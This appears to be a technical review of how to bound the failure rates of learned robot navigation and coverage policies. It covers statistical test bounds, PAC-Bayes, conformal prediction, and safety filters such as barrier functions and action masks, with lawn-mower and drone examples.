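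Randomized training can leave out the error that matters, as a weed-searching drone shows. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (van Essen, van Henten and Kootstra, 2025) describes a policy trained in simulation on random field shapes, plant positions and detection errors. The drone also received a rough map of likely weeds, with random mistakes. The researchers then replaced the simulated parts with real ones step by step, using plastic plants as weeds.

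The learned policy found 85% of the plants in full simulation and 77% in a test with real plant positions and a real detector working on stitched aerial photographs. A full-coverage planner found 98% on the same photographs, but the learned policy's path was 38% shorter. In two real flights, the learned policy found 73% and 23% of the plants.

Most of the loss came from the rough map, which was made from a high-altitude flight and contained 5% of the plants in the first trial and none in the second. When van Essen and colleagues used the second trial's map with the stitched photographs, the share of plants found fell from 83% to 35%. They stopped both trial flights by hand after about 90 steps because the drone kept repeating the same moves, even though it had a coverage map and training had penalised flying over ground it had already seen.

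### Planning for the worst world

Domain randomization maximises the average score across simulators, so it can produce a policy that fails badly in rare conditions. Suppose a lane close to a pond earns 100 points on dry grass and loses 200 on wet grass, while a lane further away earns 80 on both. If 5% of the simulators have wet grass, the close lane averages 85 points, so training favours it.

A robust Markov decision process uses the worst case instead. The designer specifies a set of possible dynamics and looks for the policy that solves

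maximise over policies: the lowest expected discounted reward over all dynamics in the set.

This favours the lane further from the pond. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such problems step by step when an imagined opponent may choose the worst dynamics separately for each state and action. This makes the calculation easier, but the result is more pessimistic because the opponent can make the grass slippery wherever slipping does the most harm.

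An exact solution guarantees that the policy's expected reward will not fall below the calculated value for any dynamics in the set. The guarantee does not apply outside the set, and a wide set can make it very weak. For example, if the set allows a 1% chance per step of getting stuck permanently, a policy that would otherwise earn 100 points is guaranteed only about 50. The guarantee also covers only expected reward, so it does not rule out collisions.

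Even this guarantee can't be obtained for the mower, because an exact solution needs a value for every state, including every possible pattern of cut grass. Designers can instead train a network against a simulated opponent, which may well make the policy more cautious. But neither the network nor the opponent is guaranteed to be optimal, so the worst reward seen in training is not a proven minimum.

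### What other robot tests leave out

Real-world trials measure the effect of a shift only if they include one. *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 38 trials of a learned pruning arm, 28 of them in orchards, in conditions from fog and mild rain to bright sun. The researchers favoured cutting points that matched the training assumptions. The trials were meant to show that the policy can work outdoors, and they do, but they are a poor guide to how it would perform on branches that don't fit those assumptions.

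*Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026) tests a harsher change by replacing whole inputs to a navigation policy with zeros. Without its reference path, the simulated robot still reached its goal by exploring, even in areas of 50 by 50 metres. But a policy may handle a missing input more easily than a plausible but wrong one, like the weed drone's map.

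A change in layout can also affect learned and classical controllers differently. *Sistema de navegación de cobertura para vehículos no holonómicos* simulated a vehicle meeting a lasting obstacle missing from its map. The learned controller kept driving toward points inside or behind the obstacle and sometimes hit it, whereas the classical controller tended to get stuck. Neither finished the task, though getting stuck is usually safer than hitting an obstacle.

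### When a planner's assumptions fail

Model-based planners face the same shifts. Suppose wet grass makes the one-dimensional robot slip steadily at 5 cm per second instead of the permitted 3 cm per second. Its error then settles at 5 cm, so a mower that left only 3 cm of clearance can hit the wall.

Even in ordinary use, these assumptions may not hold outdoors. *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (2026) notes that slow driving with frequent turns makes a robot's heading hard to estimate, especially when satellite positioning is intermittent. Paths that are optimal in theory can also be unreliable if the controller can't follow their turns.

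Shen and colleagues tested TRACE with the same range of position errors used to test C\*, in ten simulated runs per noise level on each of two maps. They measured coverage from the robot's true path, so errors in its map could not cause missed ground to be counted as covered. But the grid cells were 3 metres wide, even coarser than in the C\* test, so the results show little about strips the width of a mower blade.

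The advantage of a planner's proof is that its assumptions are written down, and a robot can often check them as it works. To check for slip, the mower can compare how far it meant to travel with how far it went. If each position reading is accurate to 2 cm, the difference between two readings can be off by up to 4 cm. Over five seconds, that is an error of up to 0.8 cm per second, so the mower can distinguish a slip of 5 cm per second from the permitted 3. If it detects too much slip, it could slow down or stop.

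This check averages over five seconds, so it can miss a short skid, and it may raise the alarm only after the error has passed its bound. Some assumptions are much harder to check. A mower with a single positioning system may not detect that all its readings are 10 cm off, and a lidar gives no warning when it misses a glass door.

Designers can also record the range of slip during a learned policy's training and monitor the mower for slip outside it, which is a useful warning. But while the planner's theorem limits the tracking error as long as its assumptions hold, no theorem connects the training range to the network's behavior, so the mower can still hit a flowerpot when its slip is well within that range.

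## What test runs can guarantee

Counting a policy's failures in test gardens gives a bound on its failure probability, provided the gardens are a random sample of those where the mower will work. This works for any network and doesn't require analyzing its internals.

### Counting failures

The patrol policy of Sepúlveda and Ruz failed on 9 of 1,000 unseen sea maps. To get a bound from this, suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of at most k failures in n independent tests is

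the sum, for i from 0 to k, of (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

If the policy's true failure rate were about 1.6%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing 9 or fewer failures in 1,000 tests. So if we see 9 failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the policy fails on fewer than about 1.6% of maps like those tested. Here, 95% confidence means that if many teams ran tests like this, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate.

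The calculation assumes that the designers fixed the policy and the definition of failure before the test. But the 9 failures come from the best of three ways of running the policy, all tried on the same maps. Choosing the best one afterwards makes it look slightly better than it is, and allowing for three attempts raises the bound to about 1.8%. Every test map had at least one valid tour, so the bound applies only to maps that have one.

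If there are no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and p is about 3/n. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes 300 runs without a failure. Most robot studies report only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Even with no failures, 20 trials can't rule out a failure rate of 14%, and 40 can't rule out one of 7%. The learned mower of Jonnarth and colleagues reached 99% coverage on all six of its test lawns, which would show a failure rate below 39% if the six were a random sample.

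Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million missions takes about three million missions without a failure, or 4.7 million if one fails. The mower took 68 minutes per test lawn on average, so three million lawns would take a single mower 388 years of non-stop work. Simulation is more practical, but it would only bound the failure rate in the simulator. At 5 milliseconds of computing per half-second step, a hundred computers could complete the three million runs in about two weeks, ignoring the time to simulate the physics.

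Testing also can't provide a useful guarantee for a policy that fails often. The simulated mower touched obstacles roughly 17 to 27 times per lawn. If any contact counts as a failure, nearly every run fails, and more runs would only make us more certain that the failure rate is high.

### Bounds from the training gardens

A separate test set is hard to collect when every test needs a real garden. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) instead obtain a bound from the training environments. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training selects a policy because it does well in those environments, so its average score there overstates how well it will do in new ones. The bound corrects for this with a penalty that depends on how much the training data changed the choice of policy.

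The method needs a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one for each new garden. The designer picks a starting distribution P₀ before seeing any data, and training turns it into another distribution, P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training gardens,

C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

Here C(P) is the expected cost in new gardens and Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training gardens. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when P equals P₀ and grows as P concentrates on policies improbable under P₀. The inequality holds for every P at once, so the designer can choose P after seeing the data.

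The cost must lie between 0 and 1, and the training gardens must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. The policy must also stay random, because if P₀ is spread over a continuous range of network weights and P is a single network, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

Suppose the designer starts with 50 candidate policies, all equally likely, and chooses one. The divergence is then ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 training gardens and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.08, so a policy that collides in 5% of the training gardens will collide in at most 13% of new ones.

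Majumdar and colleagues tested 50 steering rules on a simulated ground robot that drives for five seconds among 20 to 40 random cylinders. The table shows their bounds, which use a tighter form of the inequality and hold with 99% confidence. They measured the true rate on 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
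| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

They also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. Those flights alone show only that its success rate is above 72%. The guarantee is much stronger, but it applies to the simulated environments. The flights are evidence that the simulation was realistic enough.

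The penalty is a problem for large networks. A controller with ten adjustable numbers, trained in 100 environments, had a guaranteed success rate of 77.6% and a measured rate of 92.5%. If P₀ is a bell curve around each of the mower network's 800,000 or so parameters, and training shifts every curve by a tenth of its standard deviation, the divergence is 4,000. With 1,000 gardens the penalty is then 1.4, which makes the bound vacuous because the cost never exceeds 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 200,000 gardens. For a grasping robot, Majumdar and colleagues reused the image-processing layers of an existing network and learned distributions over only three further layers. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%.

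The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that basic PAC-Bayes bounds assume independent data. The steps of a run are not independent, because each depends on the steps before it. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole environment as one observation. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) instead accounts for the dependence through the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. The data its bound needs is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For the mower, γ is 0.99, which makes this factor 100. Earlier bounds of this type scaled with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million. The new bound gave informative lower limits on reward for simulated walking robots trained with a version of soft actor-critic,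 the mower's training method.

This bound suits coverage less well, because mown grass stays mown and the start of a run affects later steps for a long time. If the mixing time were 5,000 steps, the margin of error would still be 10 points after 8,400 runs, even for a policy fixed in advance. Treating each run as one observation would instead give a margin of 1.3 points. Underestimating the mixing time is also dangerous, because it makes the margin of error too small.

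Another recent method checks a policy after training. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) ran trained policies for 100 episodes in five simulated walking tasks and used PAC-Bayes to bound the error in predicting their discounted reward. In almost all tasks, the bounds for well-trained policies had a correlation above 0.9 with the errors in 100 further episodes. These bounds show how predictable a policy's reward is, but a mower that collides on every lawn can also have a predictable reward.

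### An error radius from nineteen runs

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to calculate a region that will contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. It works with any predictor, but a poor one gives a large region. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version for predicted paths. For example, if a program predicts where the mower will drive in the next ten seconds, the designer can use this method to find a radius around the predicted path that the mower will stay within 90% of the time.

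1. Fix the predictor, so that it can't adapt to the data that follow.
2. Record one ten-second stretch in each of 19 gardens, along with its predicted path.
3. For each stretch, note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. Suppose the results, in centimetres and in order, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 16.
4. Compute k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of stretches and α is the permitted failure probability. Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18.
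5. Use the k-th smallest error as the radius, which is 11 cm.

In a twentieth garden, the mower will stay within 11 cm of its predicted path for the whole ten seconds with a probability of at least 90%. If the new garden is no different in kind from the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It exceeds 11 cm only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of at most 2 in 20.

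Guaranteeing a smaller failure probability takes more data. For a 99% guarantee, k would be 20, but 19 stretches give only 19 errors, so the method needs at least 99 stretches. For a failure probability of one in a million, it needs at least 999,999.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration gardens, and an unlucky set can give a radius that is too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore choose a slightly higher rank. With 1,000 recordings, they use the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st, which gives 95% confidence that the radius holds at least 90% of the time.

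The radius covers one ten-second stretch, and a 68-minute run has about 400 of them. With a 10% chance of an exit in each stretch, the mower could leave its predicted region about 40 times per lawn. To keep the chance of any exit during the run below 10%, the designer could divide the 10% among all the stretches, which would take about 4,100 recordings. These recordings would also have to represent every stage of a run, from the first open lane to the last leftover strip.

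### When the policy changes the data it meets

The ranking argument needs exchangeability, meaning that reordering the recorded runs and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but successive stretches of the same run usually aren't, because the mower drives across open lawn at the beginning and searches for leftover patches at the end.

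Using the radius can also break exchangeability. Suppose the designer records how a dog moves around the mower, computes a radius for the dog's path from the recordings, and gives it to the policy. The mower then takes a different route around the dog, and the dog reacts to the new route, while the recordings only show how it reacted to the old one. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift, because the robot's own behaviour causes it.

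Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The predicted region for the pedestrian had a radius of about 0.54 simulation distance units, based on data that did not allow for the change in the car's behaviour. The pedestrian was supposed to stay inside this region 90% of the time but left it almost every time. Measuring again after each change of plan also failed in the early rounds and worked only once the plan settled.

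Their remedy assumes a limit on how strongly the environment can respond. If changing the car's plan by one unit can move the pedestrian by at most β, the new radius is the measured radius plus β times the size of the change in plan. With this correction, the radius settled at about 0.78 and the 90% target held.

They also tested the correction on a quadcopter flying among five others. The planner started with a very cautious radius r of 8 metres. The measured radius q was 1.31 metres, and the rule for shrinking the radius is

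new radius = (q + κr) / (1 + κ),

where κ says how strongly a change in the radius feeds back into the other aircraft's paths. With κ = 0.6, the first update gave 3.82 metres, and after five updates the radius was about 1.02 metres. The proof that the radius eventually settles requires κ below one third, so here it settled without a proof that it would. None of the methods had a collision in this experiment, even without the correction. The other aircraft had trained to avoid collisions with one another and reacted little to the change of plan.

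### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

The designer can also widen a bound to cover differences between the test gardens and the real ones, provided the designer states how large those differences may be. If every prediction error may be up to 3 cm larger in use, the radius grows from 11 cm to 14 cm. If instead up to 5% of real cases may be of a completely new kind, the designer can aim for 95% on the old kind, because 95% minus 5% leaves the desired 90%. With the 19 recordings, this means setting the radius to the largest error, 16 cm. Similarly, if 5% of real sea areas are unlike any test map, the bound on the patrol policy's failure rate rises from 1.6% to about 6.5%.

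Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to any new distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the training distribution. In their example, the average radius of the new obstacles was 11 cm larger. With 5,000 training environments, the collision rate was guaranteed to be at most 7.0% without this shift and 19.7% with it, while the measured rates were 5.4% and 8.2%. They could calculate the divergence exactly because they had designed both distributions, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of real gardens.

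The main weakness of all these methods is that they depend on the size of the shift. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) state in *When Environments Shift* that this size cannot be known without prior knowledge, and they estimate it from some data collected under the new conditions. Their planner observes a measure of the conditions, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial prediction errors to match. The planner then adds a margin for the generative model's inaccuracy.

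They tested this on a simulated vehicle that shares two lanes with two moving obstacles, in ten environments with increasing shifts. They trained the generative model on five of these. When the vehicle planned once and did not correct its course, a radius based on the original data led to frequent collisions. With the margin, the regions met the 90% target in all ten environments and the vehicle was almost always safe. Each planning step took 42 milliseconds without artificial samples and just under half a second with up to 1,000 of them. The slower step would only just fit between two of the mower's decisions.

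Worst-case margins can be unnecessarily wide. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) instead trains the predictor so that the shift affects it less. Across six datasets, its prediction regions were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. The gap between promised and actual coverage fell to 3.2%, so a promised 90% might be closer to 87%.

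### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, and real runs are unbiased but expensive. Badithela and colleagues combine them by running some environments both ways:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired runs.

If the mower scores 95% in simulation and does 4 points worse on the real lawns than in simulations of the same lawns, the estimate of its real-world score is 91%. Subtracting the measured gap removes the simulator's bias, however large, and the method puts a confidence interval around the result.

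In one evaluation, a robot arm picked up toy kitchen objects. With 60 real objects, the 90% confidence interval for its average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval to 0.16, with about a quarter fewer real trials than that width would have required without simulation. The proof of the interval's guarantee assumes all the objects come from one distribution. That assumption holds only approximately here, because the additional simulated objects came from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real ones.

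The saving depends on whether the simulator can predict which real trials will go well. In the first experiment, the correlation between paired simulated and real scores was 0.72. In another, with a different policy and easier starting positions, it was about −0.05, and the simulations did not narrow the interval. Adding more simulations eventually stops helping, because the small number of real runs limits the precision of the bias estimate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

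The method is of little use for rare failures. If the simulator has no glass doors, even millions of simulated runs will include no collisions with them. Sixty real runs without such a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of nearly 5%.

### Checks while the robot works

Statistical methods can also run on the robot. *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning* (Kehler, 2025) starts with a fast planner that may get stuck when obstacles don't have the shapes its proof assumes. While the robot moves, a second program samples nearby positions and simulates the planner from each one to estimate the region from which the robot can still reach the goal. If necessary, the program adjusts the planner to keep the robot in that region. Conformal prediction lets it stop some simulations early. In simulation, the method made a ground robot and a mobile arm more reliable.

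A mower with a learned policy could run a similar test in simulation on the part of the garden it has mapped. If it simulates the next minute 100 times with random slip and never hits anything, the chance of a collision in that minute is below 3% with 95% confidence, provided the map and the slip model are right. Each simulated minute takes 120 decisions, or 0.6 seconds of computing. The 100 runs would take a full minute one after another, so they would have to run in parallel.

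Other monitors judge one action at a time. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) surrounds the predicted path with a conformal region, widened to allow for a limited shift, and overrides the learned controller if any path in the region would break a rule. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a robot holding a bottle should switch to a fallback controller. Again assuming exchangeability, the probability of accepting a short sequence of actions that would spill the bottle is at most α. That risk adds up over a long run, as it does with the ten-second stretches.

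### This garden, tonight

A failure rate averaged over many gardens may be a poor guide to how a mower will perform on its owner's lawn. The patrol policy, for example, failed only at narrow bridges between two parts of an area. If 2% of the maps had such bridges, it failed on 45% of those maps. The 1.6% figure should therefore not reassure a captain whose patrol area has a narrow bridge.

Separate bounds for different types of garden are useful, but they can require too many runs. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure for each type. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a pond or a narrow gate, give 1,024 types, which would need about 300,000 runs. The mower can also build up a record in its own garden, where a hundred runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 3% as long as nothing changes, but those runs may take until the end of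 summer.

Defenders of statistical bounds can reply that worst-case proofs depend on data too. Majumdar and colleagues note that some navigation guarantees require geometric conditions, such as wide gaps between obstacles, that real environments rarely satisfy. Kehler makes a similar point about planners whose proofs hold only for certain obstacle shapes.

The reply is persuasive even for a simple tracking error bound. Suppose the proof assumes that slip never exceeds 3 cm per second, and the designer has 1,000 independent ten-second measurements that all stay below that limit. By the rule of three (3/n), up to 0.3% of ten-second stretches could still exceed it, which is more than one per 68-minute run. To show that the assumption fails in fewer than 1% of runs, the designer needs about 120,000 clean measurements, or 300 runs' worth, which is as many runs as testing the whole policy directly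 would take.

The 300 runs used to measure slip are more useful than the 300 used to count successful missions. The slip measurements apply to any garden with similar grass and slopes, even if its layout is untested, and they remain valid when the designer rewrites the planner. The mission count applies only to the network and mix of gardens tested.

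## Safety filters and fallback planners around a learned policy

A safety filter is a small piece of software between a learned policy and the robot's motors. It changes a proposed action when that action would take the robot out of a set of states known to be safe. Designers can prove that the filter works correctly without proving anything about the policy, so the policy can be large and opaque.

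Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, explains why filtering a policy's actions is easier than verifying the policy. Offline verification has to cover every state the robot might be in, and designers must repeat it whenever the policy changes. A filter only has to find safe actions for the robot's current state, though it still needs a model of the robot and its surroundings and a precise definition of "safe".

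### Approaching a wall

One common filter uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is from danger. It works in three steps:

1. Define the safe set as all states where h is at least zero.
2. Allow an action only if it satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α × h, where α is a positive constant.
3. Of the allowed actions, carry out the one closest to the policy's choice.

The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. After t seconds, h is at least h(0) × e^(−αt), which is positive, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays there.

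Suppose a mower drives straight at a wall. Let h be the gap between its body and the wall, and u its speed towards the wall. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ α × h. If wheel slip can add up to D to this speed, the filter has to enforce u ≤ α × h − D instead. The table uses α = 1 per second, D = 3 cm per second and a policy that always outputs the top speed of 26 cm per second.

| Gap to the wall | Speed without slip | Speed allowing for slip |
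|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 26 cm/s | 26 cm/s |
| 26 cm | 26 cm/s | 23 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 10 cm/s | 7 cm/s |
| 3 cm | 3 cm/s | 0 |
| 1 cm | 1 cm/s | 2 cm/s in reverse |

The filter changes nothing when the mower is far from the wall. It stops the mower 3 cm from the wall to allow for slip, and backs it away if slip pushes it closer.

A larger α would let the mower get closer before stopping, but the motors limit how large α can be. Following the speed limit u = α × h means braking at α × u. At top speed, that is 0.26 metres per second squared when α is 1, and 2.6 when α is 10. If the mower can brake at no more than 0.5, α must stay below about 1.9. This is why the definition of a control barrier function requires every safe state to have at least one allowed action that the robot can carry out. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, note that such functions are generally hard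 to find for nonlinear systems.

Mowers rarely meet a wall head-on. If the mower's heading is at an angle θ to the direct line to the wall, the condition limits only v × cos θ, where v is its forward speed. The condition doesn't include turning speed, because a round robot turning on the spot stays the same distance from the wall. The smallest change that satisfies the condition is therefore to slow down. This filter never turns the mower away from a wall, so if the policy doesn't turn it either, the mower stays at the wall.

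### Keeping an escape ready

Other filters avoid the search for a barrier function by keeping a backup manoeuvre ready. Before each step, such a filter simulates the policy's action followed by the backup. If the simulation ends in a safe resting state without a collision, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the backup that the filter checked one step earlier. The robot therefore always has a safe backup, provided it had one at the start and the model used in the simulation is accurate.

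For a mower among stationary obstacles, the backup can simply be to brake. At top speed, the mower travels 13 cm in a half-second step and needs another 7 cm to stop if it brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. The filter would therefore let it continue at full speed only if at least 20 cm ahead were clear.

Braking is not always safe, though. Kim and colleagues simulated a hospital robot in a narrow corridor with stretchers coming towards it at 3 metres per second. The robot can drive at only 2.85, so it can neither stop nor outrun them and has to duck into a side room. Their filter, PL-CBF, therefore simulates a whole library of manoeuvres:

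1. It simulates each manoeuvre for a few seconds and records the smallest safety margin along the way.
2. It keeps the manoeuvres whose margin stays positive, and works out which immediate actions would satisfy the barrier condition for each.
3. It selects the manoeuvre that leaves the widest range of allowed actions.
4. It carries out the allowed action closest to the policy's choice.

If no manoeuvre passes, the robot carries out the one with the largest margin, as a best effort without a guarantee.

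The main theorem gives a condition under which the library contains a safe manoeuvre. Suppose some possible manoeuvre would keep a margin of γ, and for every possible manoeuvre the library contains one whose path stays within δ of it. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, and δ is less than γ/L, then at least one manoeuvre in the library is safe. For example, L is 1 when the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle. If an escape clears every obstacle by 20 cm, and the library always has a path within 15 cm, one of its manoeuvres clears every obstacle by at least 5 cm. Kim and colleagues call this completeness, but it concerns finding an escape, not covering a floor. The filter never computes δ, so it can't check whether the condition holds.

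This theorem alone does not guarantee safety for the whole run. A successful simulation shows that a manoeuvre is safe for the few seconds simulated, if the robot carries it out, but there may be no safe manoeuvre at the next step. For lasting safety, Kim and colleagues require every manoeuvre to be a certified backup that ends in a set the robot can stay in forever, and every manoeuvre's margin function to be a valid barrier function. The robot's dynamics and the obstacles' constraints must also stay fixed. Under those conditions, the manoeuvre selected last time is always available.

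In 100 simulated hospital runs, the robot with PL-CBF reached its goal 86 times, collided or ran out of allowed actions 12 times, and ran out of time twice. The best competing filter succeeded in 14 runs, but it could escape only by retracing its route, which could not work against faster stretchers. A fairer comparison is with a filter that used the same library of manoeuvres as PL-CBF but selected the one needing the smallest immediate change, and it succeeded in only one run. Kim and colleagues suggest that small corrections keep the robot on course until it is too late to escape.

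On a simulated road with a patch of black ice, a car using PL-CBF had no failures in 100 runs, while filters that relied on braking alone failed in 62 to 78. For a simulated warehouse drone among 45 moving obstacles, the failure rate fell from 8% with four escape directions to zero with 64, and each decision took 23 milliseconds on a laptop. However, 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

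Kim and colleagues also ran PL-CBF on a small rover among three walking people and on a drone among virtual obstacles. Motion-capture cameras measured positions in both tests, so neither tested the robot's own perception.

### Exploring without leaving the safe set

A filter that assumes the worst possible grip slows a mower even on dry grass. The mower could measure its grip by accelerating or turning hard, but that may be dangerous beside a pond. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this conflict with a method called Dual-gatekeeper.

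At each planning step, the program generates manoeuvres that would reveal more about an unknown quantity such as friction, and pairs each with a backup. It discards every pair that fails a safety check or would exceed a limit on the extra cost of exploring. It then selects the remaining manoeuvre that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most, with a preference for short ones. If no pairs remain, it selects a backup.

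After each manoeuvre, the program removes the values that the measurements rule out. Suppose a mower loses between 0% and 20% of its commanded distance to slip. When commanded to drive 1 metre, it measures 93 cm, with an error of at most 2 cm, so the loss must be between 5% and 9%. As long as the error limits are right, this procedure never rules out the true value, so each update can safely narrow the margins.

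The first theorem covers a version that keeps the robot inside a tube around its planned path. If the conditions hold, the robot satisfies every safety constraint for every parameter value still possible and every disturbance within the limit. The predicted cost of exploration also stays within the budget, though the actual cost may not. The conditions are strong:

- The disturbance has a known limit, and the robot observes its own state perfectly.
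- A workable backup exists at every planning step, and the robot starts inside its tube.
- The tube around each informative manoeuvre avoids all obstacles and ends inside the backup's tube.

In the first of three simulated scenarios, a drone with unknown air drag reached its goal in 18.7 seconds without learning, 10.8 seconds when it learned passively from its ordinary flight, and 10.0 seconds when it also explored deliberately. In the other two scenarios, passive learning and deliberate exploration differed by less than 0.2 seconds. Most of the gain therefore came from narrowing the uncertainty, which passive learning already did.

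The second theorem covers cases where no backup is safe by construction. The program simulates each candidate 1,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and disturbances, and accepts it only if a binomial bound puts its failure probability below a chosen limit. The theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that all candidates accepted at that step meet the limit. It does not cover the moments between simulation steps or the run as a whole, over which the risk adds up.

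Naveed and colleagues tested this version on a simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip. The car completed a lap in 76.4 seconds, compared with 77.1 with passive learning and 245 without learning. In a separate test on a slippery track, they varied the failure limit. At 1%, the accepted manoeuvre had no failures in 1,000 simulations, and the car drove it without violating a constraint. At 5% and 10%, the car exceeded its tyre-force limit.

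### A mask that brings the drone home

On a grid, a filter can be a mask, as in the maritime patrol planner. In *Learning to Recharge*, Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for a survey drone that must photograph target zones on a known map. The drone's battery lasts at most 100 moves, so it usually has to land and recharge several times.

They compared three masks, each stricter than the last. The first removes only meaningless actions, such as taking off while already in the air. The second also removes moves into no-fly zones. The third also removes any move after which the drone could not get back to a landing zone. With 40 moves of charge left, for example, the drone may enter a cell only if it can return and land from there in at most 39 moves.

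A drone that satisfies this third rule can keep satisfying it by flying home. From any permitted cell, each move along the shortest path brings the drone one move closer to home and uses one unit of charge, so it can always continue. The proof assumes a grid where every move succeeds and uses the same charge. A headwind would invalidate the proof unless the designer kept some charge in reserve.

The mask also changed what the drone learned. Without a mask, two of the three trained policies never took off, and the third flew out and never came back. With the first mask, the drone crashed in 10–20% of training runs and never completed the task. With the second mask, it completed 90–95% of tasks after 120 million steps and crashed in the rest. With the third mask, it never crashed, even during training, and learned the task much sooner.

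But preventing crashes did not guarantee coverage, because a drone that could recharge could also loop forever. Some policies repeatedly took off, landed and recharged for one step. With deterministic actions and no record of past positions, the policies failed on 4.5% of tasks on their training maps, most likely because of such loops. Choosing actions at random cut this to 0.1%. With both random actions and a fading record of where the drone had been, the policies succeeded on 100% of tasks on those maps.

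On a new map with a long barrier across the middle, policies trained on ten other maps completed only 35% of tasks within 1,500 steps. The mask still kept the drone out of no-fly zones and got it home with charge left.

Later work extended both the learning and the filter. *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024) studies the same recharging task and uses the fact that rotating a map should rotate the solution. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) replaces the mask with a learned network, giving the two-network method that later steered the fixed-wing aircraft.

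Because that network can make mistakes, Theile and colleagues returned the simulated aircraft to its previous position and deducted reward after each violation during training. This keeps the network from benefiting from violations in training, but nobody can reset a real aircraft that has entered a no-fly zone.

### Learning only the order

A designer can also limit a policy to choices that can't affect completeness. In a planner based on boustrophedon decomposition, for example, a network can choose the order of the cells while the classical method plans the sweeps within them. Software can check that the ordering contains every cell once, so the worst a bad ordering can do is make coverage take longer.

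This waste is limited because travel between n cells adds at most (n − 1) × M, if no two points are more than M apart by the shortest route. For ten cells and an M of 30 metres, that is 270 metres, or about 17 minutes at the mower's top speed. The completeness proof for the sweeps remains valid without any analysis of the network.

Finding the best order in which to visit the cells is a travelling-salesman problem. *Revisiting Boustrophedon Coverage Path Planning as a Generalized Traveling Salesman Problem* (2019) also lets the planner choose the sweep pattern within each cell. The planner groups the possible patterns by cell and searches for the shortest path that includes exactly one from each group. A network could choose both the order and the patterns without putting coverage at risk.

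Researchers began using reinforcement learning for coverage planning partly to avoid hand-written rules. In *Adaptive Deep Path*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2019) note that most methods for known areas depend on rules that are hard to transfer to other settings, and they apply deep reinforcement learning to an abstract model of the coverage problem. In work described by Theile and colleagues, Kyaw and colleagues used a classical decomposition to turn coverage into a travelling-salesman problem and trained a network to solve it.

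*CPPNet* (2021) applies a network to a grid instead of large cells. The network estimates how likely each link is to belong to the shortest tour. A greedy search then builds a tour from these estimates, and a standard path-finding algorithm turns the tour into a path. The search ensures that the tour includes every point, so the network affects only the tour's length. *CPPNet* reports near-optimal tours in much less computing time than the algorithm that supplied its training examples.

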